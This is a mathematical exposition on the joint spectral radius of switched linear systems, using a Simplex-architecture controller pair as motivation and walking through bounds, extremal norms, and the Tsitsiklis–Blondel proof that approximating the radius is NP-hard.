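# The joint spectral radius and the computational hardness of deciding whether a switched system is stable

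## Switching between controllers, and what it means to decide stability

A switched linear system multiplies its state, a list of n numbers, by one matrix from a given finite set at each time step. Such systems model processes whose law of motion can change abruptly. Ninite and Jungers (2026), in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*, mention applications in networked control, mechanical engineering and epidemiology. The joint spectral radius of the set, introduced by Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang in 1960, is the largest long-run growth rate per step that any ordering of the matrices can produce. The state shrinks to zero under every ordering exactly when that rate is below 1. The rate is easy to compute for a single matrix, but for sets of two or more, computing it accurately is NP-hard, and no algorithm can always tell whether it is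 at most 1.

Engineers meet the problem when they put two controllers into one machine. Suppose a learned task policy steers a robot. It usually performs well, but nobody can prove much about it, so the designers add a simple backup controller that comes with a guarantee, and a monitor that switches between the two. Control engineers call this composite controller the Simplex architecture. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor checks both the system's state and the actions the task policy proposes. The task policy doesn't have to guarantee anything, but the backup controller has to stabilise the system, even if performance suffers.

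In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems, one for a Furuta pendulum (a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright) and one for a small rover. A neural controller runs the system by default, the backup takes over when the monitor detects danger, and the neural controller resumes once the state is safe again. One risk they list is that alternating between two controllers can itself make the system unstable.

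A little notation shows how. Let the machine obey x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the command, and let controller i compute its command from the state as u = πᵢ(x). With that controller in charge, the closed loop is x(t+1) = fᵢ(x(t)), where fᵢ(x) = F(x, πᵢ(x)). Assume that both controllers hold the machine at the same resting point, and measure x from there, so that fᵢ(0) = 0. If fᵢ is differentiable at 0, then fᵢ(x) equals Aᵢx plus an error that vanishes faster than x does. Close to the shared equilibrium the composite controller therefore behaves like

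x(t+1) = A x(t), with A equal to A₁ or A₂ at each step.

If this linear system diverges under some repeating pattern of the two matrices, so does the real machine, at least until it leaves the region where the approximation is accurate.

The assumption that the controllers share an equilibrium is reasonable for the pendulum, where both are designed to hold the upright position, and for a robot that follows a path, where the state is the deviation from the path and both are designed to bring it to zero. It fails for a backup controller that brings a moving vehicle to a halt, which Nesti and colleagues describe as a typical job for a backup. In the path-following case, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, shield a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. They provide several backup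 controllers instead of one and explicitly treat the loop under the backups as a switched system.

Their model uses continuous time. A discrete-time model is simpler and loses little when a digital controller issues commands at fixed intervals. It also rules out the Zeno phenomenon, in which infinitely many switches occur in a finite time. This is one reason the *Tutorial Ecole MACS* (2023) covers only the discrete case.

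Each matrix in the set is a mode, here the closed loop under one controller. The switching signal is the sequence σ(0), σ(1), σ(2), … that specifies which mode acts at which step. After t steps the state is

x(t) = A_σ(t−1) ⋯ A_σ(1) A_σ(0) x(0),

so every question about where the state can go is a question about products of matrices.

Arbitrary switching is the assumption that every switching signal can occur. It is useful even when the monitor's design is known, because the reasons for a switch often lie outside the model. In the architecture of Nesti and colleagues, for example, the backup can also take over because the neural network missed a deadline, which cannot be predicted from x. A system that is stable under arbitrary switching stays stable with any monitor, including a faulty one. However, a composite controller can fail this test because of a signal that its actual monitor would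 never produce. Under state-dependent switching, by contrast, the current state determines the mode, as when a monitor calls the backup whenever x leaves some fixed region.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

To measure how much a state grows, we can use a vector norm, which assigns a length to each state. One such norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. The corresponding matrix norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen any vector. In this example, it equals the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Matrix norms defined this way satisfy ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, because B lengthens a vector by a factor of at most ‖B‖, and A then lengthens the result by a factor of at most ‖A‖.

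The norm bounds what a matrix can do in one step. For the long run the right number is the spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of A. Jungers (2009), in *The Joint Spectral Radius*, recalls the standard formula that connects the two:

ρ(A) = lim ‖Aᵗ‖^(1/t) as t → ∞.

One matrix, applied for ever, drives every state to zero exactly when its spectral radius is below 1.

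Now take a positive number s and the two modes

A₁ = s · (1 1; 0 0) and A₂ = s · (1 0; 1 0),

where the semicolon separates the rows. At s = 1 this is an example from Jungers's book; with s left free it will be the running pair. Both matrices have eigenvalues s and 0, so each has spectral radius s. Set s = 0.8. Starting from the state (1, 1), mode A₁ alone produces first coordinates of 1.6, 1.28, 1.024, 0.819 and so on, with zero in the second place. There is a jump at the start, since ‖A₁‖ = 1.6, and after that the state loses a fifth of its size at every step. Mode A₂ alone takes (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8), then to (0.64, 0.64). An engineer who tested each controller separately would pass both.

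But alternate them. From (1, 0), mode A₂ leads to (0.8, 0.8), and A₁ then leads to (1.28, 0). Two steps have multiplied the state by 1.28. After twenty steps the factor is about 11.8, and it grows without limit. In terms of matrices,

A₁A₂ = s² · (2 0; 0 0),

which has spectral radius 2s². The mechanism is plain enough. A₂ copies the first coordinate into the second, and A₁ adds the two coordinates together. Copying twice in a row achieves nothing, and neither does adding twice in a row, but copying and then adding doubles the state, and at s = 0.8 the two factors of 0.8 are too weak to undo a doubling. Nor is the pair a freak of algebra that no machine could exhibit: with one actuator on each coordinate, suitable linear controllers can produce any two closed-loop matrices one likes. Jungers gives a second pair, of a more rotating kind, in which each matrix has spectral radius 0.9428 and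 the product has 1.751.

The switching rule can matter as much as the modes. Suppose a monitor applies A₂ whenever the second coordinate is zero and A₁ otherwise. Starting from (1, 0), this rule reproduces the destabilizing alternation. Swapping the two modes in the rule leaves the matrices unchanged, but every trajectory now shrinks to zero because the system stays in a single mode after at most one step.

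At s = 0.7, alternating between the modes multiplies the state by 0.98 every two steps, so the state shrinks. Infinitely many other switching signals remain, and testing them one by one is unpromising. Two modes have 2ᵗ products of length t, which is more than 10¹⁵ at t = 50, and a pattern that makes the state grow might be longer still. A short argument will settle stability for the running pair, but it is harder to determine whether some method can settle it for every set of matrices.

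### What an algorithm has to achieve

*A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) explains to control engineers the terms computer scientists use to make that question precise. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input, such as whether a given integer matrix is invertible. Each input is called an instance. An algorithm solves the problem only if it halts on every instance with the correct answer. Invertibility is easy to decide by computing the determinant and checking whether it is zero.

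A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, and then loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. When run on its own text, D would halt exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Better hardware would not help, because all reasonable models of digital computation studied so far solve the same class of problems.

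Undecidability is a property of the whole family of instances. Any single instance has an answer, and people may well find it, as with the running pair, but no one method can work for all of them.

Some undecidable problems are semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every yes-instance but may run for ever on a no-instance. The halting problem is again an example, since we can run the program and answer yes if it stops. While it is still running, we do not know whether it will stop. If a second procedure could confirm every no-instance, running the two side by side would decide the problem, since one of them would have to finish.

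The matrices here have rational entries because an algorithm needs finite inputs. A computer can read 4/5 exactly, whereas a general real number has infinitely many digits. Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that this restriction barely weakens the negative results, because a problem that is impossible to solve for all rational inputs remains impossible to solve for all real inputs.

Among the problems that algorithms can solve, the next distinction is speed. The size of an instance is the number of bits that it takes to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time, even on the worst instance of size n, is at most a constant times nᵏ for some fixed k. Stability of a single matrix is a problem of this kind. The matrix A has spectral radius below 1 exactly when the equation

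A P Aᵀ + I = P

has a positive-definite solution P, that is, a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. (Here Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix.) The equation is linear in the entries of P, so solving it is routine, and a few determinants then show whether P is positive definite. For mode A₁ of the running pair the solution is diagonal, with entries (1 + s²)/(1 − s²) and 1. At s = 0.8 the first entry is about 4.56, and the mode is stable. For s above 1 it turns negative, and the mode is unstable.

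The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes-instances have a solution that can be checked in polynomial time, even if it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. One example is maximum 2-satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether K statements in a list can be true at once, where each statement, such as "u or v", has at most two true-or-false variables. Checking a proposed assignment of truth values is quick, but with m variables there are 2ᵐ assignments. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and then P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3, 2026 that the question was still open, although proofs had just settled its algebraic analogue, VP versus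 VNP. NP-hardness results therefore carry the condition "unless P = NP", which undecidability results do not need.

NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. People routinely solve many NP-hard problems in practice, exactly or approximately.

A hardness proof uses a reduction, a procedure that translates each instance of an old problem into an instance of a new one whose answer gives the answer to the original. An algorithm for the new problem would therefore also solve the old one. So if the old problem is undecidable, the new one is too. If the old problem is NP-hard and the translation takes polynomial time, the new one is also NP-hard.

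Blondel and Tsitsiklis give a reduction from maximum 2-satisfiability to a stability question that is short enough to follow in full. Replace the variables u and v by numbers a and b between 0 and 1, and give each statement a score that is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false:

- "u or v" scores a + b − ab.
- "not u, or v" scores 1 − a + ab.
- "not v" scores 1 − b.

Let S be the total score, and consider the continuous-time system whose state is a single number with growth rate S − K. It decays exactly when S is below K. Because S is linear in each of a and b separately, it reaches its maximum where both are 0 or 1, which is an assignment of truth values. So the system decays for every choice of a and b exactly when no assignment makes K statements true. For the three statements in the list, the total is 2 whatever a and b are, so two of them can be true together but not all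 three, and with K = 3 the system always decays. With more variables the maximum is no longer obvious, and an algorithm that could quickly decide stability for every such family would quickly solve an NP-hard logic problem.

A switched system can be "stable" in two senses. Strict stability requires every trajectory to shrink to zero exponentially under arbitrary switching. Boundedness requires only that the norms of all finite products of the system's matrices stay below one common bound. A system whose only mode leaves the state unchanged is bounded but not strictly stable. Given a finite set of rational matrices, how fast can the state grow under the worst switching signal? Can an algorithm compute that rate, and how much computation would that take? Can any algorithm decide, for every such set, whether the system is stable in either sense?

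## The joint spectral radius as the exact worst-case growth rate

The most that t steps can lengthen any state is the largest norm among all products of t modes. Call this number N(t). For a set Σ of modes, the joint spectral radius is the rate at which N(t) grows per step:

ρ(Σ) = lim N(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞.

With a single mode, the joint spectral radius is the ordinary spectral radius. Rota and Strang published a three-page note on the subject in 1960 (MIT's *Gilbert Strang's Bibliography*), but most of the theory came decades later. Kozyakin (2025), in *Notes on Simplifying the Construction of Barabanov Norms*, dates the geometric approach, which studies growth through specially shaped norms, to the late 1980s. Jungers dates the surge of research to the 1990s, when the joint spectral radius was found to determine whether a wavelet (a building block for signals) is continuous.

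The limit exists because long products can be split into shorter ones. A product of length t + u is a product of length t times a product of length u, so N(t + u) ≤ N(t)N(u). For any fixed length k, a product of length t splits into q blocks of length k, with fewer than k factors left over. Therefore N(t) ≤ c · N(k)^q, where c bounds the contribution of the leftover factors and does not depend on t. As t grows, q/t tends to 1/k and c^(1/t) tends to 1, so taking t-th roots shows that the limit superior of N(t)^(1/t) is at most N(k)^(1/k). This holds for every k, so the sequence converges to its greatest lower bound. The argument is known as Fekete's lemma.

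The choice of norm doesn't matter either. Any two matrix norms agree up to constant factors: α‖A‖ ≤ ‖A‖′ ≤ β‖A‖ for all A. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) point out in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices* that the t-th root turns these factors into α^(1/t) and β^(1/t), which both tend to 1. A change of coordinates doesn't change ρ, for much the same reason. Multiplying every mode by s multiplies ρ by s, so for the running pair it is enough to study the case s = 1.

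### Bounds from above and below

Because the limit is also the greatest lower bound of the sequence, N(t)^(1/t) is an upper bound on ρ(Σ) for every t, even t = 1. Lower bounds come from repeating a pattern. Let P be a product of length t. Repeated k times, it is a product of length kt, so N(kt) ≥ ‖Pᵏ‖. Take the kt-th root of both sides and let k grow: the left side tends to ρ(Σ) and the right side to ρ(P)^(1/t). Writing R(t) for the largest spectral radius among products of length t, we get

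R(t)^(1/t) ≤ ρ(Σ) ≤ N(t)^(1/t) for every t.

This settles the running pair in a few lines. The product A₁A₂ has spectral radius 2s², so ρ ≥ s√2. For the upper bound, use the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Mode A₁ sends (x₁, x₂) to (s(x₁ + x₂), 0), and |x₁ + x₂| is at most √2 times the length of (x₁, x₂). Mode A₂ sends it to (sx₁, sx₁), which has length √2 · s|x₁|. Neither mode can lengthen a state by a factor of more than s√2. The two bounds meet, so

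ρ = s√2,

and the pair is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when s is below 1/√2, about 0.7071. At s = 0.7 the joint spectral radius is about 0.990. Every step then removes at least 1 per cent of the state's Euclidean length, whichever mode acts, and there is no need to test any switching signal. At s = 0.8 it is 1.131.

We were lucky with the norm. In the norm that takes the largest absolute coordinate, the same pair at s = 1 gives these bounds:

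| Length t | Lower bound R(t)^(1/t) | Upper bound N(t)^(1/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.260 | 1.587 |
| 4 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 5 | 1.320 | 1.516 |

Longer products do not always give better bounds. Products of odd length cannot fit the alternating pattern exactly, so both their upper and lower bounds are looser. Jungers gives a more extreme case, the pair (0 1; 0 0) and (0 0; 1 0), for which R(t) is 1 at every even length and 0 at every odd one. Because the lower bounds need not converge, we use their limit superior, the largest limit of any subsequence. Ingrid Daubechies and Jeffrey Lagarias named it the generalized spectral radius and conjectured that it always equals ρ. Berger and Wang (1992), in *Bounded Semigroups of Matrices*, proved this for every bounded set of matrices, including every finite set.

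The Berger–Wang theorem says that, for a bounded set of matrices, repeating a finite switching pattern can produce growth arbitrarily close to the worst-case rate ρ. Whether some pattern attains ρ exactly is a harder question, which a later section discusses. The theorem can fail for unbounded sets. Jungers's counterexample is the set of all matrices (1 k; 0 1) with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every product has spectral radius 1, but a single matrix can have an arbitrarily large norm.

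The theorem also yields a procedure for approximating ρ, which computes both bounds for longer and longer products, keeps the best of each, and stops once they are close enough. It always finishes, but it may take impractically long. For a large class of sets, N(t) is at most Kρᵗ for some constant K, so the upper bound exceeds ρ by a factor of at most K^(1/t). With K = 2, this guarantees an error below 1 per cent only when t is at least 70, and two modes have about 10²¹ products of length 70.

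The lower bounds converge faster. In *A Rapidly-Converging Lower Bound for the Joint Spectral Radius*, Morris (2009) proved that for a finite set, the best lower bound from products of length up to n approaches ρ faster than any fixed power of 1/n. But *On the joint spectral radius* (2021) points out that the constant in this estimate is not explicit, so the estimate can't be used to work out what length is enough for a given accuracy. The 2021 paper gives a length that guarantees a small error, but this length grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

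### One norm in place of all products

The Euclidean norm gave the exact value for the running pair after a single step. Some norm nearly does this for every set. Choose any rate r above ρ(Σ), start from any norm ‖·‖, and define a new length for each state x:

‖x‖ᵣ = the largest value of ‖Px‖/rᵗ over all t ≥ 0 and all products P of length t.

The product of length 0 is the identity, so ‖x‖ᵣ is at least ‖x‖. The maximum is finite because N(t)/rᵗ tends to zero. Now apply a mode A. Each product P of length t acting on Ax is a product PA of length t + 1 acting on x, so ‖PAx‖/rᵗ is at most r‖x‖ᵣ. Every mode therefore has norm at most r in the new measure. On the other hand, the upper bound at t = 1 says that in any norm at least one mode has norm ρ(Σ) or more. Together these facts give a second description of the joint spectral radius:

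ρ(Σ) = the infimum, over all norms, of the largest mode norm.

Beyn and Elsner, in *Infinite Products and Paracontracting Matrices*, trace this characterisation back to Rota and Strang. It involves no matrix products. To prove that the system is stable under every switching signal, it is enough to find one norm that every mode shrinks, and such a norm exists whenever ρ is below 1. The construction above is not a practical way to find this norm, because it requires every product and a rate r known to be above ρ. Practical programs search restricted families of norms instead.

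The link with stability now takes only a few steps. Suppose ρ is below 1 and choose r between ρ and 1. Each step multiplies ‖x‖ᵣ by at most r, and the two norms differ by at most a constant factor C, so

‖x(t)‖ ≤ C rᵗ ‖x(0)‖

for every initial state and every switching signal. This is exponential stability under arbitrary switching. Conversely, if some C and some r below 1 satisfy the inequality for all trajectories, then N(t) ≤ C rᵗ, and taking t-th roots gives ρ ≤ r < 1. Berger (2025), in *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems* (a different Berger), simply defines ρ as the infimum of the rates r for which such a C exists.

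Berger and Wang showed that if every infinite product of matrices from a bounded set tends to zero, then ρ is below 1, so a single rate of decay covers all trajectories. This can fail for an unbounded set. Jungers gives the example of half the identity matrix together with all matrices (0 k; 0 0). A product containing two of the latter is zero, and an infinite product containing at most one tends to zero because every other factor halves it. Every infinite product therefore tends to zero, but k can be arbitrarily large, so no bound covers all trajectories at once.

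A norm that shrinks every mode also guarantees stability under small errors in the model. If every mode has norm at most r, and each true matrix differs from its model by at most δ in the same norm, then the true matrices have norm at most r + δ. The running pair at s = 0.7 therefore stays stable under any perturbation of its modes whose Euclidean norm is at most 0.01, even if the perturbation changes at every step. Jungers uses this argument to prove that ρ varies continuously with the matrix entries. Jungers also shows that adding all weighted averages of the modes to the set leaves ρ unchanged, because the norm of a weighted average of products is at most the largest norm among those products. If the machine itself is linear, a monitor that blends the commands of two linear controllers, rather than choosing between them, therefore does not increase the worst-case growth rate.

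### Extremal norms and the worst trajectory

An extremal norm is one in which no mode has norm above ρ, so it attains the infimum. Some sets of modes have no extremal norm. For example, the single matrix (1 1; 0 1) has ρ = 1, and its t-th power is (1 t; 0 1). In an extremal norm, the matrix and therefore all its powers would have norm at most 1, but the powers grow without limit.

The trouble in this example comes from a direction that the dynamics never leave. A set of modes is irreducible if the only subspaces that every mode maps into itself are zero and the whole space. Jungers proves that an irreducible set with ρ = 1 always has bounded products. The states whose trajectories all stay bounded form a subspace that every mode maps into itself, so by irreducibility this subspace is either zero or the whole space. If it were zero, then for every nonzero state some product would at least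 double its norm, and a compactness argument shows that a product of at most T steps would always be enough, for some fixed T. Repeated doubling would then make ρ at least 2^(1/T), which is more than 1. The subspace is therefore the whole space, and all products are bounded. By rescaling, an irreducible set with any positive ρ satisfies N(t) ≤ Kρᵗ, the inequality behind the estimate of 70 steps above, and has an extremal norm.

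Irreducible sets even have a Barabanov norm, named after Nikita Barabanov. This is an extremal norm in which every state has some mode that multiplies its length by exactly ρ. Kozyakin notes that such norms can be written down explicitly only in rare cases, but the running pair is one of them. Take

|x| = the larger of |x₁| and |x₁ + x₂|/√2.

In this norm, A₁x has length s|x₁ + x₂| and A₂x has length s√2 · |x₁|, and the larger of the two is exactly s√2 · |x|. An adversary can therefore make the state grow by the full factor ρ at every step, from any nonzero state, by applying A₁ if |x₁ + x₂| is at least √2 · |x₁| and A₂ otherwise. The Euclidean norm is also extremal for the pair, but it does not provide such a rule. From the state (0, 1), for instance, A₁ leads to a state of Euclidean length s and A₂ leads to zero, so neither reaches s√2.

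For other matrices, the same calculation needs a computer. Kozyakin numerically treats one pair whose modes have spectral radii 0.576 and 0.8, so each mode is stable on its own, but the pair's joint spectral radius is about 1.0987.

A Barabanov norm also explains the two difficult theorems of Berger and Wang. If ρ is at least 1, the adversary can choose a mode at every step so that the state never gets shorter, and that trajectory does not tend to zero. To prove the theorem about spectral radii, one rescales the modes so that ρ = 1 and follows a trajectory of constant length 1. Its infinitely many points lie on a bounded surface, so it must return arbitrarily close to a point it visited before. The product P of the modes between two such visits has norm at most 1 and barely moves some state of length 1. By a lemma of Ludwig Elsner, P then has an eigenvalue close to 1. Finite patterns of modes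 therefore achieve growth rates arbitrarily close to ρ. If the set is reducible, a change of coordinates puts all its modes into block-triangular form, with irreducible blocks on the diagonal. The joint spectral radius of the set is the largest of those of the blocks, so it is enough to apply the argument to a block that attains it. Berger and Wang's original proof was algebraic, and Jungers follows a later one by Elsner.

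### Large transients

An exponential rate says nothing about the constant C in front of it. Consider a system with only one mode,

A = (0.9 100; 0 0.9).

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so ρ = 0.9 and the system is strictly stable. But the upper right entry of Aᵗ is 100t · 0.9^(t−1). Starting from (0, 1), the first coordinate is 100 after one step and 180 after two, and it peaks at about 387 after nine. The state does not become shorter than it was at the start until step 88.

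In a real machine, a disturbance that grows from one millimetre to 39 centimetres may well leave the region where the linear model, and with it the proof of stability, applies. In *Duality results for the joint spectral radius and transient behavior*, Plischke, Wirth and Barabanov therefore study the transient bound, the largest norm of any finite product, in its own right. They bound it by the eccentricity of a norm that no mode increases, which measures how much that norm distorts ordinary length. For the matrix above, the larger of |x₁| and 1000|x₂| is such a norm. It is between 1 and 1000 times the largest-coordinate norm, so no state can grow more than a thousandfold, and the true maximum is a factor of about 388.

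A norm that proves stability thus also limits the overshoot, though sometimes loosely. Anyone checking a composite controller should ask for both the rate and the overshoot, because two systems with the same ρ can have overshoots that differ by any factor.

### The boundary case

When ρ = 1, the growth rate does not determine whether trajectories stay bounded. Morris (2023), in *A Stability Dichotomy for Discrete-Time Linear Switching Systems in Dimension Two*, calls the system marginally stable if all products share a common bound and marginally unstable if some trajectory escapes to infinity, necessarily more slowly than any exponential. The running pair at s = 1/√2 is marginally stable. Its modes have Euclidean norm 1, so no trajectory grows, but alternating between them moves the state back and forth between (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) forever. The matrix (1 1; 0 1) is marginally unstable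 because it takes (0, 1) to (t, 1) in t steps.

According to Beyn and Elsner, products are bounded exactly when there is a single norm in which every mode has norm at most 1. The proof repeats the earlier construction with r = 1. So when ρ = 1, products are bounded if and only if an extremal norm exists, and a system with unbounded products must be reducible.

This leads to a complete answer in two dimensions. Morris proves that a finite set of 2 × 2 matrices with ρ = 1 either has bounded products or has a trajectory that grows linearly in t, the fastest growth possible. The products are unbounded exactly when all modes share an eigenvector and no single change of coordinates diagonalizes all the modes whose determinant has absolute value 1. Both conditions are algebraic and checkable.

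Growth is already much harder to describe in three dimensions. For some pairs of 3 × 3 matrices, the largest norm N(t) keeps switching as t grows, from nearly proportional to t at some lengths to smaller than any fixed positive power of t at others, so no power of t describes it, even roughly. For general sets, Morris describes both the range of possible growth and the problem of telling the two marginal cases apart as wide open. The second problem is the boundedness question, which is undecidable.

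### The best case and the random case

The joint spectral radius assumes that switching is as unfavourable as possible. If an engineer gets to choose the switching signal, the relevant number is the joint spectral subradius, which replaces the largest norm of a product of length t by the smallest:

ρ_min(Σ) = lim (smallest ‖P‖ over products P of length t)^(1/t).

Some switching signal drives every state to zero exactly when this number is below 1. Tsitsiklis and Blondel, who call it the lower spectral radius, found no reference to it older than a 1990s paper by Leonid Gurvits.

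Between the two extremes lies random switching. Suppose that a random draw selects each mode independently, with fixed probabilities. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average growth of the logarithm of the norm,

λ = lim (1/t) · E[log ‖P‖],

where P is the random product of length t and E denotes the expected value. Harry Furstenberg and Harry Kesten proved that the growth of a single random product settles at this average with probability 1. To compare λ with the other two numbers, which are factors per step, one takes e^λ. It always lies between ρ_min and ρ.

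The three quantities differ for the running pair A₁, A₂. Each step contributes a factor s to the product's size, which also doubles whenever A₁ acts immediately after A₂. All other successions of modes together change the size by at most a bounded factor.

- In the worst case half of all transitions are doublings, and the rate is s√2, or 1.414s.
- With a fair coin a quarter of them are, and the rate is 2^(1/4) · s, about 1.189s.
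- In the best case none are, because one mode acts for ever, and the rate is s.

At s = 0.8 the rates are 1.131, 0.951 and 0.8. A coin-tossing monitor would almost surely bring the system to rest, shrinking the state by about 5 per cent per step in the long run, but an adversary could make it diverge. Maiale, Trofimova and Guglielmi (2025), in *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family*, call the condition ρ < 1 too conservative for questions about typical behaviour. They show that for diagonal matrices whose largest entry is always in the same position, the random rate is a weighted geometric mean of those entries. They also prove that the probability of the growth rate differing from the typical one by a fixed amount decreases exponentially with the number of steps.

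Whether such results help with a composite controller depends on what causes the switching. Over twenty steps, a fair coin produces strict alternation in about two of every million runs, but a monitor that picks the mode by checking whether the second coordinate is zero can produce it every time. A switching rule that depends on the state need not behave like a fair coin, and it can produce the worst-case signal even if nobody designed it to.

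## Why computing the joint spectral radius accurately is NP-hard

Bounds from longer products converge to ρ, but with two modes the number of products doubles each time the length increases by one. For a single matrix, each further correct digit of the spectral radius takes only a little more computing time. Tsitsiklis and Blondel proved in 1997 that no algorithm can compute the joint spectral radius of pairs of matrices this efficiently unless P = NP.

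Their theorem concerns algorithms that take a set Σ of matrices with ρ(Σ) > 0 and a rational tolerance ε > 0, and return a number ρ* with

|ρ* − ρ(Σ)| ≤ ε ρ(Σ).

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius of every finite set of matrices Σ to within a relative error ε in time polynomial in the sizes of Σ and ε. This is true even if Σ consists of two matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. The size of ε is the number of bits needed to write it down, which is about 100 for ε = 10⁻³⁰, so polynomial in the size of ε means roughly polynomial in the number of correct digits.

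The proof is a reduction from satisfiability, or SAT, which is NP-hard. An instance is a list of m clauses in n true-or-false variables. Each clause joins some variables or their negations by "or", as in "x₁ or not x₃". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes all m clauses true. We can assume that no clause contains both a variable and its negation, because such a clause is always true and we can delete it.

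### Turning a formula into two matrices

A switched system can model tokens moving around a network of nodes, with the state vector recording how many tokens are at each node. At every step, each token moves along the arrow leaving its node, splits into one copy for each arrow if there are several, and disappears if there are none. This step multiplies the state vector by a 0/1 matrix that has a 1 in row a and column b whenever an arrow leads from b to a. Two different sets of arrows on the same nodes give two modes, A₀ and A₁.

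Tsitsiklis and Blondel use these nodes:

- a start node s;
- a node w(i, j) for each clause i and variable j, where a token waits for the value of variable j while clause i is not yet true;
- a dead end w(i, n+1) for each clause i;
- a node d(j) for each variable j, for tokens whose clause is already true once variable j has its value.

That makes 1 + mn + m + n = (m+1)(n+1) nodes, which is also the dimension of the matrices.

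Mode A₁ stands for "true" and A₀ for "false". Arrows lead from s to w(1, 1), w(2, 1) and so on up to w(m, 1), so one token becomes m tokens, one for each clause. The arrow from w(i, j) can depend on the mode. It leads to d(j) if giving variable j the mode's truth value makes clause i true, and to w(i, j+1) otherwise. The arrow from d(j) leads to d(j+1), the arrow from d(n) leads back to s, and no arrow leaves a dead end.

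A round from s back to s takes n + 2 steps. The first step sends out the tokens under either mode. The modes chosen in the next n steps determine a truth assignment, one variable at a time. Each token leaves the waiting nodes at the first variable that makes its clause true. If no variable does, the token reaches a dead end. The last step returns the other tokens to s, also under either mode. A round therefore turns one token at s into as many tokens as there are true clauses, so an adversary who wants the fastest growth has to find the assignment that makes the most clauses true.

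The smallest interesting case has one variable x and two clauses, which gives six nodes and 6 × 6 matrices. Compare the formula "x and x", treated as two separate clauses, with "x and not x":

| From node | "x and x": A₁ | "x and x": A₀ | "x and not x": A₁ | "x and not x": A₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | w(1,1), w(2,1) | w(1,1), w(2,1) | w(1,1), w(2,1) | w(1,1), w(2,1) |
| w(1,1) | d(1) | w(1,2) | d(1) | w(1,2) |
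| w(2,1) | d(1) | w(2,2) | w(2,2) | d(1) |
| d(1) | s | s | s | s |
| w(1,2) | none | none | none | none |
| w(2,2) | none | none | none | none |

For "x and x", applying A₁ three times turns one token at s into two, and no choice of modes gives faster growth, so ρ = 2^(1/3), about 1.26. For "x and not x", one of the two tokens reaches a dead end whichever mode acts in the middle step. Each round ends with as many tokens as it began with, so ρ = 1. The two pairs of matrices differ only in the arrows that leave w(2, 1).

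### A gap of one clause

In general, suppose that some assignment makes all m clauses true. Let P be the product of the n + 2 modes in a round that spells out this assignment. It turns one token at s into m tokens at s, so m is an eigenvalue of P, and

ρ ≥ m^(1/(n+2)) if the formula is satisfiable.

Now suppose that no assignment works. Every route from s back to s takes exactly n + 2 steps, so tokens that leave together return together. Whatever modes the adversary picks, each complete round spells out some assignment, and at least one clause is false under it. A round therefore multiplies the number of tokens by at most m − 1. A long product may also contain an incomplete round at each end, but tokens split only at s, so the incomplete rounds contribute at most one more factor of m. After t steps a single token has become at most m(m−1)^(t/(n+2)) tokens. Taking t-th roots removes the extra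 factor in the limit, and

ρ ≤ (m−1)^(1/(n+2)) if the formula is not satisfiable.

By the same count, if the best assignment makes M of the clauses true, with M at least 1, then ρ = M^(1/(n+2)).

Tsitsiklis and Blondel argue slightly differently for the upper bound. They claim that for an unsatisfiable formula every product of n + 2 modes has norm at most m − 1, where the norm is the largest row sum. This can fail for a product that starts in the middle of a round. With the four clauses x, x, y and "not y", m − 1 is 3, but a product that sets y to true, returns the tokens, sends out new ones and then sets x to true has a row sum of 4. Counting complete rounds avoids the problem, so the theorem still holds.

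For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, the matrices have 51 × 201 = 10,251 rows. If the formula is satisfiable, ρ is at least 200^(1/52), about 1.10726. If not, ρ is at most 199^(1/52), about 1.10716. These bounds differ by only about one part in 10,000, so computing ρ to within 1 per cent is not accurate enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

A tolerance of ε = 1/(4m(n+2)) is small enough to tell the two cases apart, because the ratio of the two bounds always exceeds 1 + 1/(m(n+2)). In the example, ε is 1/41,600, which takes about 16 bits to write down. Building the matrices takes polynomial time, so an algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the sizes of Σ and ε would decide SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

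Unless P = NP, the argument also rules out algorithms that the theorem does not cover, those whose running time is polynomial in the dimension of the matrices and in 1/ε itself, rather than in the number of digits of 1/ε. Each further digit of accuracy could multiply the running time of such an algorithm by a fixed factor. In the reduction, 1/ε is only 4m(n+2), which is at most eight times the dimension of the matrices, so the algorithm would still solve SAT in polynomial time. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) pointed this out in a footnote to their survey, and Blondel and Nesterov (2008) wrote out the proof in *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius*.

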